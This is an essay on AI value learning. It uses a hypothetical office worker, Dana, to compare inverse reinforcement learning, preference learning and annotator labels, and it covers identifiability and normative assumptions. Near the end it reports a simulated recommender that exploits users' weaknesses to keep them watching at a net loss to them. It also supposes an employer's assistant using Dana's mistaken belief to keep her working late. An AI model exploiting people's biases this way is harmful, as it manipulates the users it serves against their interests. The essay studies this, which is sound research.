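Varied records are more useful than many records of the same thing. The formula for averaging several annotators also applies to averaging several behaviours. Suppose that ten behaviours each correlate with a value at 0.15. If they correlate with one another at 0.5, as ten late evenings might, their average correlates with the value at only 0.20. If they correlate with one another at 0.1, their average correlates with it at 0.34. A developer would therefore learn more from how Dana spends a free Saturday, what she does when her manager is on holiday and which jobs she applies for than from another month of door records. *Data for IRL* similarly argues against relying on social media merely because it is easy to collect. Comparing contexts also helps to identify norms, since a priority that Dana drops when her manager is away may never have been her own.

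Longer records show more of a plan and may include the event that changed someone's behaviour. If Dana began staying late the week after colleagues lost their jobs, fear becomes a much better explanation. But people's values change, and a record of several years may mix Dana's old values with her current ones. For this reason, *Data for IRL* recommends collecting data continuously. It also suggests using other people's behaviour to fill gaps, because many values are shared. That is reasonable for inferring that Dana doesn't want to be hurt, but risky for explaining why she stays late, because it would bring back the assumption that people who work late are ambitious.

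A developer should also record what Dana knew and what else she could have done. A few questions can cover much of this, such as whether she chose to stay, when she last had a realistic chance to leave, and what she thought would happen if she did. Skimina and colleagues' participants answered the question about choice several times a day by tapping on a phone. Dana can answer these questions more easily than one about her deepest values, though she may still hesitate to tell her employer's software that she is afraid of being dismissed. Several of Koo and colleagues' participants were similarly reluctant, admitting in pilot sessions that they had withheld their most sensitive conversations even after learning that the researchers would delete the text.

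## The same case under inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

An assistant could also learn why Dana stays late without asking annotators, by inferring a reward function from what she does in the evenings, as in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or from her choices between options, as in preference learning. Annotations, behaviour and choices are easiest to compare if each counts as evidence about the same hidden reward function. Most of the method for this comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in line with that person's reward function. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do.

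### Three rules for reading evidence

For behaviour, Jeon and colleagues use the softmax rule, which resembles the rule for inferring goals in mazes:

probability of choosing an option = e^(β × its reward) / sum over all the options of e^(β × reward)

As in that rule, a higher β means more reliable choices. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. Each evening, Dana can stay or leave.

When a researcher shows someone two options, A and B, the same rule becomes the Bradley-Terry rule:

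probability of choosing A over B = e^(β × reward of A) / (e^(β × reward of A) + e^(β × reward of B))

In preference learning, the researcher knows which options were on offer, whereas a system learning from behaviour has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward function.

Third-party labels don't fit the softmax rule. An annotator picks the label that seems true, not the one that would be best for Dana. A table of probabilities can take the rule's place. This one describes an annotator who is right 70% of the time:

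| What Dana wants | Annotator answers "career" | Annotator answers "free evenings" |
|---|---|---|
| The career | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Free evenings | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In all three cases, the system multiplies its prior odds by how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

### Dana's odds

Suppose Dana wants either the career or free evenings, and the system initially considers both equally likely. If she wants the career, staying is worth 1 more to her than leaving. If she wants free evenings, leaving is worth 1 more. With β = 2, she does what she wants on 88% of evenings and the opposite on 12%. Each late evening therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "career" by e² ≈ 7.4, and each early one divides them by 7.4. Four late evenings out of five give

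7.4⁴ / 7.4 = 7.4³ ≈ 403

or odds of about 403 to 1. The result depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, the same week gives only about 4.5 to 1.

It depends even more on whether Dana was free to leave. If pressure at the firm would keep her there four evenings out of five whatever she wanted, her week is equally probable under both hypotheses and the odds stay even. If the system assigns even a 1% probability to such pressure, the odds fall from 403 to about 72, and at 10% they fall to about 9.

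More weeks like this one would not help. After four such weeks, a system that assumes free choice reaches odds of about 26 billion to 1. A system that allows a 10% chance of pressure ends up at about 6 to 1, lower than after the first week, because a steady four evenings out of five is slightly more likely under pressure than under free choice.

The evidence can even favour the opposite conclusion. Suppose Dana's manager required her to stay on four of the evenings and let her choose on the fifth. The four evenings are uninformative because she had only one option. Only the fifth evening, when she left, counts as evidence, and it favours "free evenings" by 7.4 to 1.

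A hypothetical choice avoids this problem. A researcher could ask Dana to choose between two jobs with the same salary, one with long hours and good prospects and one that ends at five. If the difference in reward is again 1, a single answer shifts the odds by a factor of 7.4, much less than a week of freely chosen evenings would. But the shift is easier to trust because her manager has no influence over the options.

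If three annotators work independently, are each right 70% of the time and all answer "career", their answers multiply the odds by (0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 12.7. If they all apply the same theory of why people stay late, they will give the same answer, which multiplies the odds by only 2.3, as one annotator's answer would. If their shared theory is that anyone who stays late wants a career, they would answer "career" whether or not it was true, so their answers don't change the odds.

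The figure of 70% is also generous. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.40, using the conversion on W. W. Norton's page on personality judgement, and strangers do slightly worse than that even for extraversion. For emotional stability, where strangers' correlation was 0.08, the figure would be 54%, and three independent annotators would together shift the odds by a factor of about 1.6.

Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their likelihoods, which here would give 403 × 7.4 × 12.7, or about 38,000 to 1. This is valid only if the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed. Labels from annotators who saw only the door records do not meet this condition, because they are based on evidence that the system has already counted. These labels should change the odds only to the extent that the annotators used knowledge the system lacks, such as how people in Dana's line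 of work usually behave.

### Assumptions about human error

The calculation assumes that Dana's mistakes are random, but people's mistakes often follow a pattern. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a system that allows for false beliefs and temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away might be worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person prefers to wait for the $110, but switches to the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

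Some people foresee such reversals and others don't. In one of the researchers' examples, a person sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Another person with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the shop. If Dana booked a class for half past six to get away from her inbox, she too would be avoiding a temptation she foresaw.

The researchers then considered someone who had gone to the doughnut shop twice and taken the long way to the café once. A system without a model of temptation infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The researchers' system gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it suggests that people don't simply count choices. It is weaker evidence that the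 system was right, because the judges were outsiders interpreting someone else's behaviour, as annotators do. Evans and colleagues name finding another standard as a priority.

Systematic errors can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan et al., 2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell which one they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, a realistic Dana wouldn't apply for a partnership she had almost no chance of getting, whether or not she wanted it. An over-optimistic Dana might apply, which would show that she wants it, as long as the observer knows she is optimistic.

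One response is to learn people's errors from data together with their preferences, as Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) proposed in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that a system can't determine whether it has learned the errors correctly unless the possible errors are limited, and a formal result about planners and reward functions supports them. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention. Habits then make sense as a way to avoid constant planning, and decisions people have thought about for longer count for more. A job Dana accepts after weeks of thought would be stronger evidence of her preferences than another late Tuesday. This seems a better assumption than random error, but Dana's door records can't confirm it.

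### What people believe when they choose

Preference learning is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an AI system's outputs and developers train the system to produce the kind people prefer. Standard versions assume either that people judge only what they are shown, or that they judge each decision as if the system will act perfectly afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people's choices also depend on how capable they think the system is.

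Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one. In a simpler version, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one leads to a second decision that gives either 10 or −10. An evaluator who believes the system will get the second decision right 90% of the time expects 8 from the risky action and prefers it. If the trained system gets it right only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −2, so the evaluator's preference makes the system worse even though the evaluator has the right goal and answers honestly.

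Dandekar and colleagues also calculate how much harm a false belief can do. In a simplified setting where the system obeys every preference, an evaluator who misjudges the value of one action by δ causes a loss of at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 10, so a small misjudgement can lead to a much larger loss over a long task. In a study with human evaluators, simple interventions that changed people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Researchers could therefore improve the data by telling evaluators what the system can do.

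Suppose Dana is choosing between an assistant that negotiates with her manager about a promotion and one that blocks off her calendar from six. If she expects the first to embarrass her, she picks the second. A system that ignores this expectation raises its odds that she wants free evenings by a factor of 7.4, even though she wants to advance her career.

Preference learning also depends on which options the researcher offers, and in real datasets these can be too similar to capture the differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models and found that the people's preferences varied much more. The paper's remedy is to generate deliberately varied options, and simple prompts were enough to improve the results greatly.

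Labels have a corresponding weakness, since the probabilities in the annotator's table depend on the annotator's theory of other people.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Even with a correct model of how Dana chooses and unlimited records of her choices, more than one reward function may fit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with several kinds of data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A method cannot distinguish between two reward functions that would produce the same data. This ambiguity, called partial identifiability, is harmless if both reward functions would also lead the assistant to act the same way.

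Suppose a year of late evenings gets Dana promoted with a probability of 20%, and the system has learned that such a year is worth 1 to her on average. The average could come from very different values:

| What Dana values | Worth of a late year with promotion | Worth of a late year without | Average at her firm (20% promoted) | Average at another firm (60% promoted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
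| Being at her desk | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quiet work without promotion | −3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

At her present firm, all three versions of Dana behave identically. Moving to the other firm would be a great improvement for the first, make no difference to the second and be a mistake for the third. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a system learns only from behaviour like Dana's, its learned reward function is essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different consequences in a new environment. The result assumes that rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself, which seems reasonable for someone who may care about promotion.

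The researchers also describe a second ambiguity, called potential shaping. A system can credit Dana for reaching a promising position and take the same amount back when she leaves it, without changing which actions are best. An observer therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether each finished budget is rewarding in itself or only a step towards a partnership.

Comparisons can resolve more of this ambiguity. A researcher can ask Dana to compare a late year that ends in promotion with one that doesn't, and her answer distinguishes the first row of the table from the third. In theory, unlimited comparisons between short stretches of activity can determine the reward for everything that can happen, but only if people's answers are noisy in the right way. Without noise, Dana would choose the career job every time, whether she slightly preferred it or cared about little else. With noise and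 β = 2, she chooses it 88% of the time if the difference in reward is 1, and 98% if it is 2, so the researcher can infer how strongly she prefers it from how often she chooses it.

Nobody can ask Dana the same question thousands of times and get independent answers, and real people don't follow the softmax rule exactly, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are most useful for deciding what data to collect. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, so records from Dana's previous job may help more than another year of records from the current one.

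### When Dana knows the assistant is learning

Standard IRL assumes that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption. It describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, and only the person knows what that is. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should therefore learn to help that person get coffee, not to seek coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

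In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49, someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02, but a robot that interprets this choice correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. Acting like an expert working alone is therefore not always the best way to teach, and designers should expect users to depart from it.

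If Dana knew that her assistant was learning from her evenings, she might leave at five on a quiet day to show it what she prefers. An assistant that expects her to teach it would learn more from that evening than from an ordinary early departure. An assistant that uses standard IRL would give that evening the same weight as any other, and might also infer from an evening she spent demonstrating a spreadsheet that she enjoys spreadsheets.

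The approach requires Dana and the assistant to agree on what her signals mean, and it assumes that she knows what she wants and doesn't change her mind. If she doesn't know whether she stays for the career, she can't teach that to the assistant. The game has no role for outside annotators, but Dana can do their job by telling the assistant directly what she wants.

### What a single number leaves out

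All the methods so far produce one number for each outcome. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a utility function of this kind discards the connections between values. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. A system that learns only that being vaccinated has high utility for her can't infer that she wants to avoid the flu, or that she would lose interest in the vaccine if she were already immune.

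He proposes calculating an outcome's value from what it leads to:

value of an outcome = its worth in itself + the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes

Suppose a year of late evenings is worth −2 to Dana in itself, a promotion is worth 10, and she believes that staying late raises her chance of promotion from 10% to 40%. The total value of the late evenings is −2 + 0.3 × 10 = 1. If she learns that hours don't affect promotion, the value of the late evenings falls to −2. A system that had stored only the 1 would keep helping her stay late.

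De Font-Reaulx also thinks this structure makes it possible to predict values that people never get to show. He is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, even though he has never seen that person encounter one. A scorpion would threaten things nearly everybody values, such as health. This answers the worry that values are too complicated to infer from a limited sample of behaviour, at least for values that serve other values.

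His criticism applies more to a list of utilities than to IRL in general. An IRL system can assign the reward to promotion and use a model of the firm to calculate what a late evening is worth. The harder problem is the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues describe, since behaviour alone may not show whether the reward comes from the promotion or the evening itself. Asking Dana why she stays late would provide some evidence, though she might be wrong about the reason.

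Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences has no basis for extending them to new situations. Many of these reasons involve what philosophers call thick concepts, such as honesty or helpfulness, which both describe an action and evaluate it. Deciding whether an action is helpful, for instance, involves working out what the other person was trying to do.

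They also doubt that people can always put their values on one scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democratic country, where they are in severe danger of poverty, and emigrating to a secure life without political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better, yet they aren't equally good. If Dana chose the career job half the time, the Bradley-Terry rule would imply that the two jobs were worth exactly the same to her. A small pay rise for one should then make her prefer it, but it may not if she can't compare a career with time at home.

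A reward function that scores one moment at a time also can't easily express the importance of keeping a promise. Leaving at seven may be fine on most evenings but wrong on the evening Dana promised to be home by six. Developers can add the promise to the description of her situation, but only if they know that promises matter. A function that scores whole histories avoids this problem but can fit any behaviour, because it could give 1 to exactly what Dana did and 0 to everything else.

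Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs the values against one another as far as possible, and then decides. Value labels mainly concern the first stage. An annotator can say that the career job offers achievement and the other offers time for people close to Dana, but only her choices or her account of them can show how she weighs the two. The researchers accept that reward learning can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale. For a general assistant, they would replace the goal of satisfying preferences with standards for what a good assistant does, which the people it affects would have to agree on. Under such standards, an assistant could remind Dana of her promise even if its model predicted that she would rather work.

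### Methods that combine choices and values

Some researchers keep the values separate and learn the weights from choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a value means in a particular setting (its grounding) from how much weight a person gives it. They represent each value's meaning as a reward function, and a person's overall reward as the weighted sum of these functions. They tested the approach on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes on a network based on Shanghai's roads. The drivers' weights were hard to learn because the values were correlated. If the quickest route is usually also the cheapest, choosing it doesn't show whether the driver cares about time or money.

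*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to groups of people. For each pair of options, a person says which is better in terms of each value and which they prefer overall. The method learns what each value means from the answers about single values, and how much weight each person gives it from their overall preferences. It then groups people with similar weights. The researchers use comparisons because a reward function learned from behaviour may identify the best actions but fail to rank the others.

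Overall preferences can thus supply the weights that labels leave undetermined. In the earlier choice between a demanding project and a talk with Dana's manager, the talk was better if the weight on achievement was below about 0.45. If Dana says she prefers the talk, the assistant learns that her weight is probably below that.

The second method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much they care about it. That may be true in medicine, the researchers' example, but Epstein and colleagues found considerable disagreement about which values social media posts express. If Dana thinks achievement means doing careful work and her colleagues think it means promotion, the method may record this disagreement about meaning as a difference in weights. Both methods were tested on simulated agents, which don't misunderstand questions. A weighted sum also assumes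 that values can be compared on one scale.

A more modest combination labels the values in existing preference data. In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers assigned one of seven groups of values to each of 6,501 texts from an Anthropic dataset of preferences between chatbot conversations. "Information seeking" accounted for 37% of the texts, "wisdom and knowledge" for 31%, and "justice and human and animal rights" for 3%. A model trained on these labels was about 80% accurate, and the researchers used it to label the rest of the dataset and two others.

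The five annotators practised together at length, then reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85 on 200 texts, which shows that they could apply their scheme consistently. But they labelled both the conversations people chose and the ones people rejected, so the percentages describe what the conversations were about more than why people preferred one of them. If Dana asks a chatbot for train times and picks the politer of two replies, the label "information seeking" describes her question but not the reason for her choice. Comparing the labels of chosen and rejected replies to the same question would be a better way to find that reason.

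To build OpenAI's CoVal dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*, 2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries for their reasons directly. Participants ranked four responses to a question on a contested subject, then rated six criteria for a good response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset has 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per question. The participants' views on how chatbots should behave also informed OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

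To score a response, the researchers add up the weights of the criteria it meets. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. For example, a criterion rated 8 on average by 16 people has a weight of 16, while one rated 8 only by the person who wrote it has a weight of 8. The researchers then divide the total by the highest possible score.

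In a follow-up with 982 people and new responses to 140 of the questions, people preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on about three quarters of the pairs. The criteria therefore reflect the crowd's average preferences much better than a particular person's. They may also give an incomplete account of people's reasons, because participants wrote them after ranking the responses and seeing ready-made examples. Some criteria contradict each other. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average wanted the response to take a clear side but also to give the arguments for and against.

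For Dana, a stated criterion could be much more useful than another choice. If she picks the job that ends at five and rates "nobody judges me by how late I stay" at 9, the assistant learns that she may be worried about her position as well as short of free time. It can then ask her about redundancies, which weren't part of either hypothesis in the original calculation.

### Choosing which signal to collect

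Jeon and colleagues suggest that a system should request whichever kind of feedback is likely to be most informative, after allowing for cost. In their simulations, demonstrations were best at the start, when the system had little information, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. For Dana, this would mean starting with the door records and then asking her about jobs. Labels can be useful even earlier, because updating the odds only reweights explanations already on the list. If one annotator writes "avoiding home", the system has a third hypothesis to test, even if the label is poor evidence for it.

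| Signal | Cost | Information in Dana's case | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, read by IRL | Low for the records, high for finding out what Dana knew and could have done | 403 to 1 from one week if she chose freely, none if pressure produces the same pattern | A wrong model of her options or errors |
| Choices, read by preference learning | Dana's time, and the work of designing good options | 7.4 to 1 from one choice | Answers that reflect her beliefs or the options shown |
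| Third-party labels | Annotators' pay or the cost of running a model, plus a check against people's own accounts | 12.7 to 1 from three independent annotators who are right 70% of the time, at most 2.3 to 1 if they share one theory | A wrong theory of other people |

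## Whether labels settle what behaviour leaves undetermined

Every calculation of Dana's odds used a rule for how she chooses, and changing the rule changed the odds. According to Shah's summary of Armstrong, a system can't learn both the rule and her wants, even from plenty of data, "without more assumptions." Annotators' labels are one possible source of those assumptions.

### Planners and reward functions

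Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. Together these produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

A system that watches Dana can learn only her policy π, and many combinations of a planner p and a reward function R give the same π, much as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. Any reward function is compatible with Dana's behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and does what Dana does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows her entire policy, so observing her for longer wouldn't solve the problem. Records from another firm wouldn't solve it either, though they help with the ambiguity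 that Skalse and colleagues describe.

Suppose Dana stays late from Monday to Thursday and leaves at five on Friday. All of these combinations produce that week:

| Dana | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each thing she did, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Produces this week whatever the reward function is | 0 for everything |
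| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each thing she did, 0 for anything else |
| Frightened | Plans sensibly, but overestimates how much long hours protect her job | High for keeping her job, lower for an evening at home |

A helpful assistant would leave the rational Dana's week as it is, because she already has everything she wants. It could do nothing for the indifferent Dana, and it would get the anti-rational Dana out of the office at once. Only the frightened Dana would benefit from learning how her firm decides whom to dismiss.

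Guessing among the reward functions compatible with Dana's behaviour could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever plan the assistant follows, at least one of these functions makes the plan's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

Nobody would believe in an anti-rational Dana, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits Dana also generates her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three odd pairs take only a little more code than the policy. For example, the rational Dana's reward function needs only an added instruction to give 1 when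 an action matches the policy and 0 when it doesn't. The odd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be.

The frightened Dana probably takes more code to describe than the anti-rational Dana. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the frightened Dana's description is 50 bits (about six letters of text) longer, the prior odds against her are about a quadrillion to one.

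Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd pairs are close to the minimum length, but they only argue that realistic pairs are not close to it. A realistic planner has to include the size of every bias. For example, people change how much they offer for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a realistic description must specify whose judgement it follows.

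This argument is plausible, but simplicity would not single out the frightened Dana even if it were wrong. If she were as simple as the odd ones, simplicity would produce a tie instead of a wrong answer. It would also still fail to separate her from her mirror image, whose rewards all have the opposite sign and whose planner pursues the opposite of its reward. The mirror image wants to be dismissed but acts to keep her job, and describing her takes only a couple of extra minus signs.

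Other measures of simplicity do no better. Accounting for the program's running time makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three odd pairs, but not a mixture in which Dana is indifferent in the mornings and perfectly rational in the afternoons. Someone could design a programming language in which the right description is the shortest, but they would need to know the right description first.

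### Labels as normative assumptions

A system therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, which favours some planners or reward functions over others and can't be derived from observed behaviour. One of Armstrong's readers proposed assuming that people's actions serve their values better than most alternatives would. This excludes the indifferent Dana, for whom everything is equally good, and the anti-rational Dana, for whom anything else would be better, but not the rational Dana, who wants exactly what she does. Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* says that people see themselves as having a few complex preferences rather than many simple ones. Assuming this would exclude the rational Dana too, because she has a separate wish for each evening of the week.

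Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, think a full list of such assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, and they treat labelled examples as normative assumptions too. Suppose an annotator labels Dana's week "security", and the system accepts this as a true statement about her reward function. That label rules out all three odd Danas, because none of their reward functions involves security. But it doesn't settle how well she pursues security. If staying late is a good way to keep her job, the assistant should help her do it, but if it is useless, the assistant should correct her. Annotators would have to label errors as well as values, for instance by writing "thinks, wrongly, that long hours protect her".

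Errors are hard to label because the same behaviour can be an error in one setting and a preference in another. In *Anchoring vs taste*, a person offers £1 or £3 for a bar of chocolate after seeing a wheel land on £0.01 or £100, and does the same after a film scene reveals whether the bar has nuts. The prices shift by the same amount, but people would call the wheel's effect a bias and the nuts' effect a matter of taste. *Normative assumptions* adds a case in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer. Armstrong places the buyer's response somewhere between bias and rational behaviour, and considers it perfectly rational if the exchange is broadcast to the world. In *Three anchorings*, which makes a similar comparison, he suggests that IRL of human preferences can start once AI systems can tell such cases apart.

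People separate these cases by judging which influences ought to matter. One reader pointed out that someone might enjoy being swayed by random numbers, in which case paying for that pleasure would be no more irrational than buying a cinema ticket. People reject this explanation because they know, independently of the prices, that this isn't the kind of thing anyone cares about.

IRL and preference learning also need normative assumptions, but researchers usually put them in a formula. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) objects that the usual models often miss how people decide, for example when they use rules of thumb. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) instead studies whether researchers can influence people to express preferences more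 as the formula assumes. With labels, a developer can correct particular cases without finding a better formula.

However, a system that learns people's errors can exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day and earns a reward if the user watches to the end. Each video has five numbers for features that relate to people's tastes, such as genre, and five for tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching numbers for preferences and five for weaknesses. A system given all ten of the user's numbers got users to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with 46% for one that always chose the video they would like best. But the net value to users, after subtracting what they could have gained by spending the time on something else, was about −2.4 per video with the first system and about 3 with the second.

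Among the systems that tried to maximise viewing, those given only the user's preferences did the least harm, and Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer to teach a system values directly than to teach it biases and let it deduce the values. The simulation assumes that tricks are worth nothing to the user, so it illustrates the danger without measuring it. Still, this favours labels that name what Dana wants. If her employer's assistant had learned that she overestimates the protection long hours give her, it could use that belief to keep her at her desk.

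### Shared empathy modules

The theorem seems to conflict with everyday life, since people work out what others want all the time. In Armstrong's *Poker example*, Alice is playing against Bob and calls, meaning she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want Bob himself, think he has the better hand, and hope that losing will put him in a good mood. Her call rules out the other two combinations of belief and desire, but it doesn't show which hand she thinks is better or what she wants.

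In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes that an observer could find out whether Alice wants Bob or money by watching her in other situations, for example by seeing how she responds to Bob's flirting or what she confesses to her closest friends. But the observer would rely on a model of how people in love behave. An Alice who wants Bob yet acts in every situation like someone who wants money is logically possible, though not recognisably human.

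Armstrong explains this shared model by supposing that everyone has an "empathy module", which estimates what other people want from their behaviour, and a prediction module, which uses the estimate to forecast what they will do. He thinks evolution has left these much the same in everyone. If Anna and Ben both watch Dana, then

Anna's reading of Dana ≈ Ben's reading of Dana ≈ Dana's reading of herself

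where Dana applies the same module to her own thoughts as well as her behaviour. On this account the theorem and everyday experience are both right. Nobody can get from behaviour to wants without assumptions, but people are born with similar ones.

The evidence that Anna and Ben agree with each other is stronger than the evidence that either agrees with Dana. In the experiment with pretend customers, outside annotators agreed with one another about emotions far more than with the person who had felt them. Armstrong also mentions successful prediction as a reason people trust their readings, but he notes that the two modules evolved together, so their success is unsurprising. Successful prediction also would not show that a reading is correct, since reading Dana as anti-rational predicts her week as accurately as reading her as frightened.

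Almost any annotator can supply the shared assumptions that rule out explanations that aren't human. These assumptions are much less useful for choosing between ambition, fear and avoiding home, because all three are human motives. To choose between them, an observer needs the same ordinary kind of evidence that would give Alice away, such as what Dana does when her contract becomes permanent.

Programmers build their own interpretations into AI systems even when they think they are only fixing bugs. In Armstrong's example, someone building a clickbait detector collects examples of clickbait, trains a neural network on them and adjusts its settings until the results look decent. Clickbait is what people are likely to click on but don't really want to read, so the programmer relies on their own idea of what readers want, both when choosing the examples and when judging the results. Armstrong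 thinks this is fine as long as the programmer knows it is happening and checks whether other people would judge differently. Similarly, a developer might see the label "achievement" on a record of a mother working through her child's birthday and change it to "security". The developer may be correcting an error, or may just be unable to imagine making that choice.

### Asking people about other people's answers

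Developers might try to avoid interpreting behaviour by asking people what they value and using a labelled collection of lies and half-truths to train a model to discount lies. *Normative assumptions* objects that this is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". Dana could lie about whether she lied when labelling her own statements, and if somebody else labels them, the developer is using one person's biases to judge another's.

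The objection proves that no label can vouch for itself, but a second opinion can still help. Suppose that 70% of what office workers say about their motives is true, and that a labeller judges such statements correctly 80% of the time, whether they are true or false. A statement that the labeller marks as true is then true with a probability of

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.90

The improvement disappears if the labeller believes workers' flattering stories about themselves and marks everything as true. The developer also needs a basis for the 80% figure. The developer can check a server to see whether Dana lied about sending an email, but for lies about why she stays late, the developer can only consult more people or assume that labellers who spot factual lies also spot lies about motives. The accuracy of any additional people would also need checking, so the developer eventually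 has to rely on an assumption, which may be reasonable.

Armstrong replies that all training data consists of human answers in some sense, and that some ways of collecting them are better than others. He would first train a system to recognise the emotions and personal stories that people consider important, such as shame or regret, and only then train it to interpret what these imply about people's values. Regret is useful because it often identifies an error. If Dana says "I knew I should have gone home", she describes both what she wanted and how she failed to get it. But the outside annotators who labelled emotions often missed fear, so the first stage would need labels from the people who had the feelings.

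### Learning how people read one another

Armstrong argues in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that developers can extract the assumptions people already use and apply them to anyone, instead of working out the right ones in the abstract. A commenter replied that this is no easier than learning values directly, because the human method of inferring preferences is also hidden. Observers' judgements come from a method and its errors, just as Dana's behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner, and the judgements alone don't show which parts come from the method and which from the errors. The commenter also rejected any AI design that would act on someone's current opinion of another person's values, since that opinion could rest on bad information or confused philosophy.

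Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions was no easier but didn't think it was impossible. He proposes looking inside the person. People imagine situations and mark some outcomes as better than others, and he would treat these marked mental models as the raw material of preferences. The paper on the theorem illustrates this with two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants the money, provided the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists looking at the planner's internal structure among the ways round the theorem.

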